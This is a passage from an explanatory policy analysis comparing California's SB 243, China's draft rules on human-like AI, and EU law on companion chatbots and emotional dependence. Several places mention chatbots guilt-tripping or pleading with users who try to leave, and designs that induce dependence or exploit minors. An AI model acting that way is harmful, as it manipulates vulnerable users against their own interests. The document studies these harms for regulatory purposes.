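California's Senate Bill 243, which governs companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines them as systems that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some game characters and voice assistants. A general chatbot that remembers Anna and consoles her arguably fits the definition, but *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends that the law unambiguously include such systems.

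Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft also required operators to keep chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement. The law therefore has no general ban on guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye.

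China addresses the goodbye more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The final rules were due to apply from 15 July 2026. The draft barred providers from setting emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and it required emotional companions to stop when the user asked to leave. That would rule out both pleading with the user to stay and saying "one more thing".

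The draft also told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. A company would therefore have to monitor Anna's moods to protect her, even if she would never have agreed to that. These rules don't cover ordinary feeds. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid algorithms that induce addiction and require providers to let people turn off personalised recommendations.

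| Rules | Feeds | General chatbots | Harms they mainly address |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | Yes, if AI selects the content | Yes | Significant harm, including psychological harm |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Only with biometric data | Only with biometric data | Intrusion and unfair treatment |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Only in part | Manipulative design, risks to mental well-being |
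| California's SB 243 | No | If they can sustain a social relationship | Suicide risk, mistaking AI for a person, harm to minors |
| China's draft on human-like AI | No | If they simulate a personality and interact emotionally | Manipulation, dependence, extreme distress |

### Whether lost capacity counts as harm

None of these laws lists a weaker ability to regulate one's own emotions as a harm. The Chinese draft comes closest, because it covers dependence and replacing other people. But that ability can weaken without dependence, as Carla's did in the earlier table.

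The AI Act could cover a severe loss of people's capacity to regulate their emotions, since significant harm includes psychological harm. A regulator would need evidence that the system had eroded this capacity, and that it had used a manipulative technique or exploited a listed vulnerability. If a chatbot openly soothed adults who had asked for it, the case would probably fail for lack of manipulation or exploitation, however much capacity they had lost. A case about teenagers would have a better chance, because the company might be exploiting their age even if it hid nothing.

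*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes reforms that would address gradual change better than SB 243 does. They include separating emotional support from engagement targets and limiting how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. Large platforms would also have to publish independent audits of whether heavy use goes with more loneliness and less human contact. But these audits could miss erosion, because Anna might see her friends as often as ever yet be worse at calming herself when they aren't there. Regulators could add a version of the withdrawal test described earlier, but they would have to decide how large a loss counts as significant harm.
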